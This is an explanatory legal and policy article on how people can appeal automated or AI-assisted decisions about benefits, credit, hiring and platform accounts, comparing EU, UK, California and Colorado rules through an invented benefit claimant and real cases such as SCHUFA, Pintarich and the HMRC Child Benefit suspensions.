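# Appeals against AI-assisted decisions: reaching the automated step, pausing harm and independent review

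## How an automated output becomes a decision, and what an appeal is

An appeal against an AI-assisted decision is a request by the person affected for someone with the power to change the decision to review it. These decisions are common in public benefits, health insurance, hiring, lending, education and on online platforms. Software produces a score, flag, ranking or recommendation about a person. An employee then adopts it, and a payment stops, an application is rejected or an account is closed. The value of an appeal depends on whether it can examine the software's part in the decision or only the human part, whether it can pause the harm until someone rules, and whether the reviewer is independent enough to disagree with the system.

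The *automated step* is the part done by software, which may use machine learning or just compare two databases and list the mismatches. Its *output* is whatever it produces in one case. In the *final human decision*, a person adopts, changes or rejects the output and gives the decision its effect. An appeal is *internal* if the body that made the decision hears it, and *external* if an outside body does.

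### One claimant, from data to appeal

In an invented case, Joan rents a flat and lives on a benefit of 900 a month, which an agency pays only to people whose income is below a limit. In March she sells her car for 2,400 and deposits the money in her bank account. The agency's software receives the bank record, classes the deposit as undeclared income and gives her claim a fraud score of 78 out of 100. The agency has set its threshold at 70, so the software flags the claim. An officer opens the case, finds nothing that contradicts the flag, and signs the decision. The April payment does not arrive, and Joan appeals.

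Her trouble began with a wrong record, and she is the person best placed to spot the error, provided somebody tells her which record the decision relied on. The closest real parallel is from Britain, where in 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, used airline passenger data to look for parents who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office (2026) reported in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* that the data recorded intended travel, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have left. Flight records also missed people who came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. Even the record of an ordinary return flight could be missing. The Detail, in *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, reported the case of Simon Pilbrow, who flew from Heathrow to Vienna and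 back for a five-day holiday and later received a letter saying that HMRC had no record of his return. He knew that the letter was wrong, but nobody could have known that from the data match alone.

Bank data also have weaknesses. Business Day's *Sassa fraud detection hits beneficiaries 'unjustifiably'* (2026) quotes a figure from Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, who said that 54% of exclusions based on bank checks from one South African relief grant were erroneous. Howson is a critic of the checks, but she described the same problem as in Joan's case, where a one-off receipt pushes someone over an income threshold without any fraud.

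A score can also be wrong when every record is right, because it is an estimate drawn from other people's cases. Joan cannot detect such an error from her own case, or tell whether it came from a bad model or was a good model's occasional miss. Only someone who can compare many scores with what investigators later found can tell. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for review, while staff make the decisions. IBTimes UK, in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, cited research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews found a payment error. That figure describes the reviews, not the new model. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare its scores with what reviews find.

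Official wording can hide a step like this one. When an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, the department replied that it does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That reply is compatible with the trial, because if the model picks a claim for review and the review leads to an investigation, the referral was not direct.

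The legal question for Joan is whether her income exceeds the limit, and a fraud score does not settle it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which sets out the recommendations of a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, warns against letting the software's factors replace the legal criteria. An applicant should be able to give the reviewer relevant facts that the software left out.

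The agency also has to choose a threshold. Suppose that a threshold of 70 flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 are ineligible, and a threshold of 85 flags 300, of whom 200 are ineligible. The higher threshold spares 500 eligible people an enquiry but lets 200 more ineligible claims through. No fact about Joan settles which is better, and the people able to question the choice are managers, analysts and auditors, who can also miss things. HMRC's pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the 2025 rollout looked back five years. Nobody had planned the change, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun because the share of claimants who matched stayed much the same. One result was that the search could catch parents of children born after the supposed absence.

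A flag is also only a reason to look further. *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the DWP's October 2026 announcement that banks will check accounts against eligibility rules, says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. A rule determines what happens after a flag, and that rule may be unlawful. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. But nobody changed the software, so when an official found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once.

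The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people were affected before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, and quality checks missed the error. This was a *system fault*, an error in data, model, threshold or rule that affects many cases in the same way. A job seeker who appealed on the usual ground, that she had a good excuse, could correctly lose on that ground without anyone finding the fault, because finding it required comparing the statute with what the software did.

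Agencies tend to describe the officer who makes the decision as the safeguard. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making because staff made each decision to suspend a payment. Those staff suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and HMRC later confirmed 59% of them as eligible. In the pilot, experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. For the rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, so they had rather little evidence when they decided whether to suspend a payment.

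Joan's officer might instead have had the receipt for the car in the file and signed anyway. That would be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. Joan cannot see what the officer did, but a supervisor could find out if the agency records how often officers reject a flag and what they open before they sign.

The missed payment is the one event in the chain that the claimant is sure to notice, and it may come without any finding against her. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that in New Zealand the ministry wrongly suspended some people's benefits because it was slow to process the forms in which claimants confirmed their circumstances, and that it could not say how many people were affected or for how long. HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before claimants had answered anything. Weekly calls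 from these claimants rose from 132 in mid-September 2025 to 2,798 five weeks later, or from 4% to 13% of open enquiries. The calls, along with approaches from MPs, alerted HMRC to the problem. Its count of Child Benefit complaints had not risen.

Those claimants could request a Mandatory Reconsideration, which is an internal appeal, and could appeal further after that. But HMRC ran a simplified payroll check across the open cases and automatically reinstated payments for 5,327 of them by mid-November. Individual appeals would probably have reached the same result more slowly. Appeals can still reveal a system fault, which is one of the public benefits Lawfare claims for them.

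### Appeals and other remedies

Joan could ask for several things that resemble an appeal.

| Remedy | What it involves | When | What it may leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The agency tells Joan why the payment stopped | Usually after the decision | The decision stands |
| Data correction | The agency relabels the deposit as a car sale | At any time | The record changes, and the 900 may stay stopped |
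| Opt-out | A person decides her case without the software | Before the decision | It comes too late once the payment has stopped |
| Human check | An officer examines the output | Before the decision takes effect | Joan does not start it and may never hear of it |
| Appeal | Someone with power to change the decision looks again | After the decision | The same fault may remain in other people's cases |
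| Lawsuit | A court rules on whether the agency broke the law | After the decision, often much later | The court may send the case back to the agency |

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which answers "why this decision?", from a challenge, which answers "was it correct?" People most often confuse the two. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but she still cannot verify the score or test what would have changed it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail, and an explanation fixes only the first: the person may not know the reason for the decision, may have no evidence to test it, may have nowhere to take that evidence, may face a forum without clear standards, or may win and see nothing corrected.

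UK data protection law treats the human check differently from a human review after the event, though the two are easy to confuse. New provisions have applied since 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, by the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), they cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes *human involvement*, the part that people play during the decision-making process, from *human intervention*, a review that the affected person requests after a solely automated decision. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May (ICO,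 2026). The reviewer should have authority to change the decision, access to all the relevant data the system used, and a duty to consider new evidence. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the affected person does not start them.

Human intervention in this sense is a form of internal appeal. The ICO lists it separately from the rights to make representations and to contest the decision, but accepts that people may in practice exercise all three at once.

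Joan has a right to human intervention under these provisions only if her officer merely signed the decision. If the officer played a meaningful part, the decision was not solely automated and the right never arises. The better the agency can show that the officer was meaningfully involved, the less she can claim under data protection law, and she then depends on whatever appeal the benefits legislation gives her. Where the law draws that line is a separate question, and the ICO (2026), in the impact assessment for its guidance, notes evidence that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently.

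Much of the current debate goes back to *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021). Responding to American proposals for controls on whole systems, Kaminski and Urban argued that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They sorted possible designs into four archetypes along two axes, one from fixed rules to open standards and the other from procedure to substantive rights. Later work, such as *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, extends the idea to rights that groups could hold.

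### Why reach, timing and independence depend on one another

Suppose that Joan's reviewer receives only the officer's note, "undeclared income, high risk". The reviewer can confirm that the officer followed procedure, but cannot challenge the score without seeing it. Unless Joan knows that the deposit counted against her, she has no reason to send in the receipt for the car. Even if the whole file is disclosed, the grounds of appeal may be unclear. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) asks whether people may contest the data, the process or the use of an algorithm at all, and on what grounds anyone can object when the software did exactly what its designers programmed it to do.

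There is some evidence on how much access matters, but it comes from litigation and enforcement rather than ordinary appeals. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers won 1 of 11 without access to evidence about the system and 101 of 109 with at least partial access. Most of this gap may not be an effect of access, because strong cases attract good lawyers, who obtain documents. Stewart, an independent researcher, also coded every case alone. In borderline cases, he counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is also a feature of strong cases. He presents the result as diagnostic, not causal. It is consistent with the argument about Joan's reviewer but doesn't prove it.

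A reviewer who sees the file also needs the freedom to act on it. *Reviewer independence* means that the reviewer's position, information and incentives leave them free to reach a different result from the system's. A reviewer who manages the officer and has a savings target to meet may uphold the decision even after seeing the complete file. An outside judge has no such target, but still depends on the agency for every fact if they receive only the officer's note.

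The ICO's draft gives an organisation one month to act on a request for human intervention, and up to two more in complex cases. Three months without the benefit cost Joan 2,700, and her rent is still due every month. A *pause*, the suspension of a decision's effects while an appeal is pending, would keep her in the flat. To get one, she may have to show that her appeal has some prospect of success, and for that she needs to know about the deposit. If she wins in the fifth month, the agency can pay her the 4,500 it owes, but it can't give her back the flat if the landlord has let it to someone else.

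Compensation fills only part of this gap. Australia's employment department, in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, promises to consider each person's circumstances at the time of the unlawful cancellation. HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated and offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. When auditors asked how claimants had fared, HMRC pointed to the low total, but this is a poor measure of how many people suffered a loss because it excludes those who didn't apply or couldn't prove one.

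## What counts as the decision that can be appealed

Joan can appeal against the decision to stop her benefit. In most legal systems she can't appeal against the score of 78 that came before it, because the score is a preparatory step. Under the American Administrative Procedure Act, which is typical, courts review an agency's final action, and review a "preliminary, procedural, or intermediate" step only as part of that review.

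This rule makes sense because most preparatory steps never lead to a decision against anyone. If the officer had found the receipt for the car and closed the file, Joan would have lost nothing, and a lawsuit about her score would have been pointless. An agency would also struggle to finish a case if people could litigate each memo in it separately. And the claimant gives up little in theory, since she can normally challenge the final decision because of an error in the preparation.

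The last of these reasons assumes that a person made the final decision. If the officer signs whatever the software flags, Joan can challenge only the signature, not the automated step that settled her case. A job applicant may have even less to challenge if no one opened her application. A bank that refuses a loan because of a credit agency's score often can't explain the score, because the agency calculated it.

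Courts faced this problem long before machine learning. In *Oleificio Borelli v Commission* (1992), an Italian olive-oil company had applied for European money to build a mill. The regional authority gave an unfavourable opinion, and the European Commission had to refuse because it could not fund a project without a favourable one. The EU Court of Justice held that the national courts had to hear a challenge to the opinion, even if national procedural rules did not provide for one. That opinion was legally binding, but a fraud score almost never is. Legislators and judges have therefore had to decide how much practical weight an output needs before people can challenge it, and they have reached quite different answers.

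### "Solely automated" in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes *profiling*, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or creditworthiness. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

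The right to contest is the closest thing in the GDPR to an appeal, but it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from avoiding this rule by adding a token human step. For human involvement to count, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

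The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four articles. Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, which helps a claimant like Joan, whose file contains little more than a score and a signature. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C contains the safeguards, including human intervention and the right to contest. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so a government could change the test without a new Act.

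The European Commission proposed its own revision of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would reword the article as a permission with conditions and let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the change. Because the revised article would keep the word "solely", it would do more to widen what companies may automate than to change which decisions people can contest.

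### When a score is itself the decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice weakened the protection that a human signature gives. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the results to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind her score and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

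The Court separated three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases, and the Court relied on that finding for the third condition. The Court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

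The Court's main reason was that treating the score as only preparatory would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it refused no loans, and the bank would escape it because one of its employees had signed the refusal. The applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not have the information. The reasoning resembles *Borelli*, except that the Court looked at what lenders did in practice rather than what the law obliged them to do.

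This is persuasive, but "draws strongly" is a difficult test to apply because the Court did not say how strongly. The same score could be a decision if one bank follows it but only information if another weighs it against an interview, and a credit agency may not know how a given bank uses its scores. The applicant knows even less. She would need to find out how often the bank lends to people with scores like hers, and the bank holds that evidence. The judgment also concerned two separate companies, whereas Joan's agency calculates its own scores. She would more naturally argue that her officer's involvement was token, although the Court's concern about gaps in protection also supports her.

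An Australian court had ruled the opposite way five years earlier. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had asked the tax office to waive the interest on a large debt. An officer entered some details into a computer, which generated a letter from a template. The letter offered to settle the account for about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him the letter had been a mistake and he still owed interest.

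Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as some outward expression of it. The officer had never made up his mind about waiving the interest, so the letter expressed no decision, despite what it appeared to promise. Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while computers took over some or all of decision-making without human mental input. In his view, the letter should have counted as a decision because a reasonable reader would have thought that the tax office had made one.

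Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to what its computer had produced, and Joan wants to undo what a computer produced, but the majority's rule could hurt both of them. On the majority's reasoning, if a payment is stopped without any human thought, there may be no decision to review. The most fully automated cases would then be the hardest to challenge under a statute that provides for review of decisions. Australian legislators had already seen part of this problem. The social security legislation, for example, treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the decision of the department's head. Such clauses give the claimant something to appeal against, but Parliament has to write one into each statute that needs it.

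The problem arose in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023) even though a human was clearly involved. A visa officer refused Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, a permit to start a business in Canada because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave at the end of his stay. The immigration department used software called Chinook to process such applications, and Haghshenas argued that the refusal could not be called reasonable until the government explained how the software affected results. The Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but considered this irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. The court instead reviewed whether the decision was fair and reasonable on the record.

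The result is fairly easy to defend on the facts. The department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool that displays application data, and Haghshenas relied on general doubts about its reliability. The reasoning is more worrying. A refusal can look quite reasonable on the record if software has determined what the officer saw, and a court that treats the software as irrelevant has no reason to check what it showed. The judge feared putting process above substance, but if the software left out the decisive document, that omission would be why the decision was wrong in substance.

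### "Substantially replaces" in California

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 with a compliance date of 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, the rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially replace" seems to cover more than "solely automated", since a substantial replacement need not be complete.

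The definition makes the rules much narrower. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore don't apply when a loan officer meets this test and agrees with the software, but they do apply if she stops reading the files.

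California's test is therefore close to the British one in substance but more definite, so a business can train its staff to meet it and an investigator can check each part. Still, like Joan under UK law, the person affected has a claim only if the human involvement was inadequate.

### "Materially influences" in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an Act on automated decision-making technology, can apply even when a human is involved in the decision. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, housing, lending and education. It replaced the state's first law, passed in 2024, which dealt with discrimination by high-risk AI systems and never took effect.

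Software "materially influences" a decision under the Act if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision (one that is not too small to matter) and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that this leaves no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. The firm also expects most evaluative tools to meet the test, because a business would have little reason to use a tool that made no difference.

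The three triggers compare as follows.

| Trigger | What brings a decision within it | What takes a decision out | What the person can then request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated (EU, UK) | No meaningful human involvement, and a legal or similarly significant effect | An employee with real authority who considers the case | Human intervention and a chance to contest, though EU law allows other safeguards where a statute authorises the automation |
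| Replaces or substantially replaces (California) | The business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement | An employee who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result | An opt-out beforehand or a human appeal afterwards, with exceptions |
| Materially influences (Colorado) | The output is more than a de minimis factor and affects the outcome | Incidental, trivial or clerical use | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

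The Act left much room for argument about what is de minimis, and it allowed the attorney general to settle the matter by rule. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards. Both would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the result was consistent with it, and the decision-maker either saw it or received information that it had screened. The business could rebut this presumption with evidence, but the two standards differed over what evidence would be enough.

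Suppose a manager has to promote one of two employees, Ana or Ben. The software scores Ana at 55 and Ben at 80. The manager looks at the scores, reads both personnel files, interviews both candidates and promotes Ben. The presumption applies to Ana's rejection under either standard.

Under the first standard, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", not merely smaller than that of other factors. The company would need to show that the manager's judgment was independent of the score. A note of her choice, written before she saw the score, would be good evidence. Her interviews alone might not be, because she already knew the scores when she conducted them.

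Under the second, a factor is de minimis unless it is substantial. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager had analysed substantial other information, that this information supported the result, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. The interviews and files would probably be enough. Ana would then have no right to notice or review under the Act, even though the manager's conduct was the same.

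Trade associations wanted the narrower test or an even narrower one. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) complained in July that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and asked for narrower rules, partly because companies would face different duties in different states. The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) supported the second version of "de minimis" and asked the department to strengthen it. The privacy group EPIC instead joined two consumer and children's organisations in urging stronger rules.

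The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Its standard was closer to California's, but it kept a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). One of the draft's examples, described in National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), is almost Ana's case: a promotion tool that scores candidates is presumed to influence the decision even if the manager interviews everyone and reads their files. The company could use the interviews as evidence to rebut the presumption, but it could not treat the Act as inapplicable merely because the interviews took place.

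Mondaq (2026) lists the evidence that the October draft made relevant, including whether the manager consulted the output, whether she independently analysed substantial primary evidence, and whether she reached a different result. Two further considerations are especially useful: whether internal instructions tell staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software processes data that a person could not reasonably review or reproduce. For example, a manager can check a score based on six performance reviews, but she can do little to check one based on thousands of recorded keystrokes, however long she spends.

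At the hearing stage, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking for a narrower presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on the Chamber's behalf that several provisions of the draft went beyond the statute, and urged the department to bring the presumption back to the statutory standard. This argument has some merit. The Act requires that an output affect the outcome, and a result can match the output without being affected by it, as when a manager would have chosen Ben anyway.

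But someone has to carry the burden of proof, and it is better to place it on the company, because the company knows what its manager saw, when she saw it and what she wrote down, and Ana doesn't. This also gives companies a motive to keep records. The presumption gives Ana limited help, because only the attorney general can enforce these parts of the Act, and the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. It will mostly matter when a company's lawyers are deciding whether to send Ana a notice at all.

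The department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication (National Law Review, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the adopted test in *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, if the output filters or narrows the information that people consider, or if the tool makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. The last condition closes a gap in the August presumption, which depended on a human decision-maker's view of the case and so was poorly suited to decisions in which no human had taken part.

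Colorado may not enforce the Act in early 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) issued an order that also covers any law replacing it. The order gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on the motion, though xAI may decide not to file one.

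The order postpones enforcement and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), also protects companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to that fourteenth day. An employer that sends no notices in January may therefore never be investigated or penalized for it, even if the Act survives.

The Act also covers fewer people than its trigger suggests. It lists public benefits among its fields, but the department took the position in its October cover letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. Its main duties apply to health insurers and most other bodies under the federal health privacy law only as employers. A claimant like Joan, or a patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment, would therefore gain little from the widest of the three triggers.

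### The ranking that keeps an application unread

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of an employer that uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose Priya, an applicant, ranks 43rd. A recruiter reads the top ten applications carefully and hires one of those people. The employer can truthfully claim that a human made the hiring decision, even though nobody made a decision about Priya.

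Under the GDPR, the employer would probably argue that the recruiter chose to interview ten people and so decided against the rest. That argument is weak because the recruiter knew nothing about Priya except her position on a list, and the recital that explains Article 22 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. If an outside company produced the ranking, Priya could also rely on *SCHUFA*, because an employer that interviews only from the top of a ranking draws strongly on it.

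California's trigger should also apply, since looking at a list does not amount to analysing other relevant information about the people on it. But Priya may still have no appeal. Zweifel-Keegan notes that employers need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for tools they use solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that the tools work for this purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Priya would have to dispute that the tool meets these conditions before she could appeal her own result.

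Colorado's trigger fits her case best, since the ranking narrowed down which applicants the recruiter considered. Barnes & Thornburg give a similar example, in which a manager sees a ranking of several hundred applicants and interviews mainly those at the top. SIFMA argued that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable for the ten applicants whose files reached the recruiter, but no one reviewed the other 77 after the sorting.

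The triggers would raise different questions if the recruiter opened all 87 applications but spent ten seconds on each, with the rank displayed at the top. In Europe, the employer could then reasonably argue that a person was involved, and the dispute would be about whether ten seconds of review can be meaningful. In California, it would be about whether the recruiter analysed anything. Under Colorado's October draft, the presumption would still apply to Priya, and the employer would have to explain the ten-second reviews.

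### The flag that only opens an investigation

A flag usually falls outside all three triggers, and it probably should if it only prompts an officer to look into the claim. If the software flags Joan's claim and an officer then asks her about the deposit, accepts the receipt and closes the file, she has lost only an afternoon. If the officer investigates properly and finds real undeclared income, the evidence supports the decision without the flag. Allowing appeals against flags would also warn people who are committing fraud.

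Colorado's legislators went further and excluded fraud prevention, including identity checks and monitoring, from the definition of a consequential decision. The exclusion's wording does not distinguish between a flag that leads to a question and one that leads straight to a closed account. A business that wants to avoid the Act therefore has some reason to label its scoring as fraud prevention.

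A flag can have an effect of its own, as a Dutch court recognised in 2020. The case concerned SyRI, a government system that combined data from many agencies and reported people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The District Court of The Hague found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no direct legal consequence and an investigator still had to look into the case. The court left open whether such a report met the exact definition in Article 22, but it struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life.

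The problem is harder when the flag takes effect before anyone investigates. HMRC, for example, stopped Child Benefit payments when it opened its enquiries. Staff made each of those suspensions, at least formally. On some platforms, the software makes the suspension by itself and a person checks it afterwards.

Drivers for Uber took this question to the Dutch courts. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud and could automatically block a driver's access to the app. Uber argued that the block was temporary and that specialists investigated before Uber closed an account permanently. In 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam accepted this and held that the temporary block, though automated, had no lasting effect and so did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. But in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several permanent closures as solely automated decisions,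 because Uber had not shown that its specialists' part in them was much more than symbolic.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026, and Uber is appealing. The case has not settled whether a temporary block that a person checks later is already a decision.

Uber has a sensible case on that question. If every block were a decision under Article 22, a platform could not freeze a hijacked account for an hour without first finding a legal exception and offering the account holder a way to contest it. The European authorities' guidelines also treat a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of a significant effect, which suggests that very short interruptions usually do not count as significant.

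But a temporary block can cause a lasting loss. A driver who earns 150 euros a day and waits ten days for the check has lost 1,500 euros, and may have missed a car payment. A finding in his favour does not bring back the passengers. A later human check can correct the error, but it doesn't show that the first ten days had no effect. Whether the block is a decision should therefore depend on how long it lasts and what the person loses during that time. Otherwise, a platform could avoid Article 22 by labelling each block provisional and delaying the check.

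### The summary that leaves something out

Suppose Joan's file has grown to 60 pages. The agency gives it to a language model, which writes a one-page summary for the officer. The summary mentions an unexplained deposit of 2,400 but omits the receipt on page 41. The officer reads the summary, thinks about it carefully and stops the payment. No step in the process produces a score or recommendation.

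A European court would probably start from the fact that a human made the decision. Joan's best reply is that the authorities' guidelines expect the officer to consider all the relevant data, and this officer did not. Yet officers have always relied on summaries, and no one would call a decision automated because a junior colleague had prepared the file. The comparison with *SCHUFA* is also awkward because the summary is hard to describe as profiling. The officer drew strongly on it, but it did not evaluate Joan or predict anything about her.

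In California, the test would be whether the officer analysed "any other relevant information". On a strict reading, the rules cover a decision by an officer who read only the summary, because that officer analysed nothing else. A business would reply that the summary contained the relevant information and that its employee analysed it.

Colorado's Act expressly addresses summaries and mostly excludes them. Software that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review is not automated decision-making technology. This is in tension with the presumption about outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees, since a summary that reduces 60 pages to one does exactly that. But the exclusion applies first, so if a tool is outside the definition, the question of its influence does not arise.

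The word "solely" limits the exclusion. Both standards that the Colorado Department of Law proposed in its August notice would have given that limit some force, because they defined an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". If the model writes that Joan's bank account received 2,400 on 14 March, it has summarised a record, but if it writes that her explanation is inconsistent, it has characterised her, and the agency could no longer claim that the model only summarised. Language models slip from summary into characterisation within a sentence, often unprompted, so a business would need to examine the summaries themselves as well as the purpose for which it bought the tool.

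Even then, the test is better at finding opinions than omissions. Joan's summary contained no opinion and every sentence was accurate, but she lost the payment because it left out the receipt. The *Haghshenas* approach would not reveal this either if the court saw only the officer's reasons and the page he relied on. With the full file, the court could find the receipt and set the decision aside as unreasonable without deciding anything about the software. In practice, Joan needs access to all 60 pages and a reviewer willing to read them.

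## Which parts of the automated step an appeal can examine

A reviewer who is willing to examine the automated step behind the officer's signed decision still has to know what Joan is disputing. She could dispute the *data* about her, such as the bank record that lists a car sale as income. She could dispute the *output* in her case, which is the fraud score of 78, or the *threshold* of 70, which is a rule the agency applied to that score. Or she could object to the agency's *use of the software at all*, for example because its makers designed it to find organised fraud and it handles one-off deposits badly.

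Challenges usually get harder to win further down this list. If Joan is right about the deposit, the agency corrects one record, but if she is right about the software, it may have to reopen thousands of cases. She is also less likely to have the evidence she needs for the later challenges.

| What she disputes | What she has to show | Evidence she needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A record about her is wrong or incomplete | The record and something that contradicts it | The agency has the record, and she often has the contradicting document |
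| Output | The software miscalculated, or would have scored her differently on correct data | All the inputs, the version of the software that scored her and a way to rerun it | The agency or its supplier |
| Threshold or rule | The cut-off is unlawful or unreasonable | The policy behind it and the errors that other cut-offs would produce | The agency, although the law itself is public |
| Use of the software | It is unsuitable for this decision, or the law does not allow it | Tests, audits and results for many people | The agency, its supplier and any auditors |

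The receipt for the car is the only item in the table that Joan is likely to have at home, and it may not be enough. Suppose the software would have given her 72 without the deposit. Her score would still be above the threshold, even though she was right about the data. She needs someone to rerun the software to find this out. Otherwise, she needs a reviewer who ignores the score and checks whether her income exceeds the limit.

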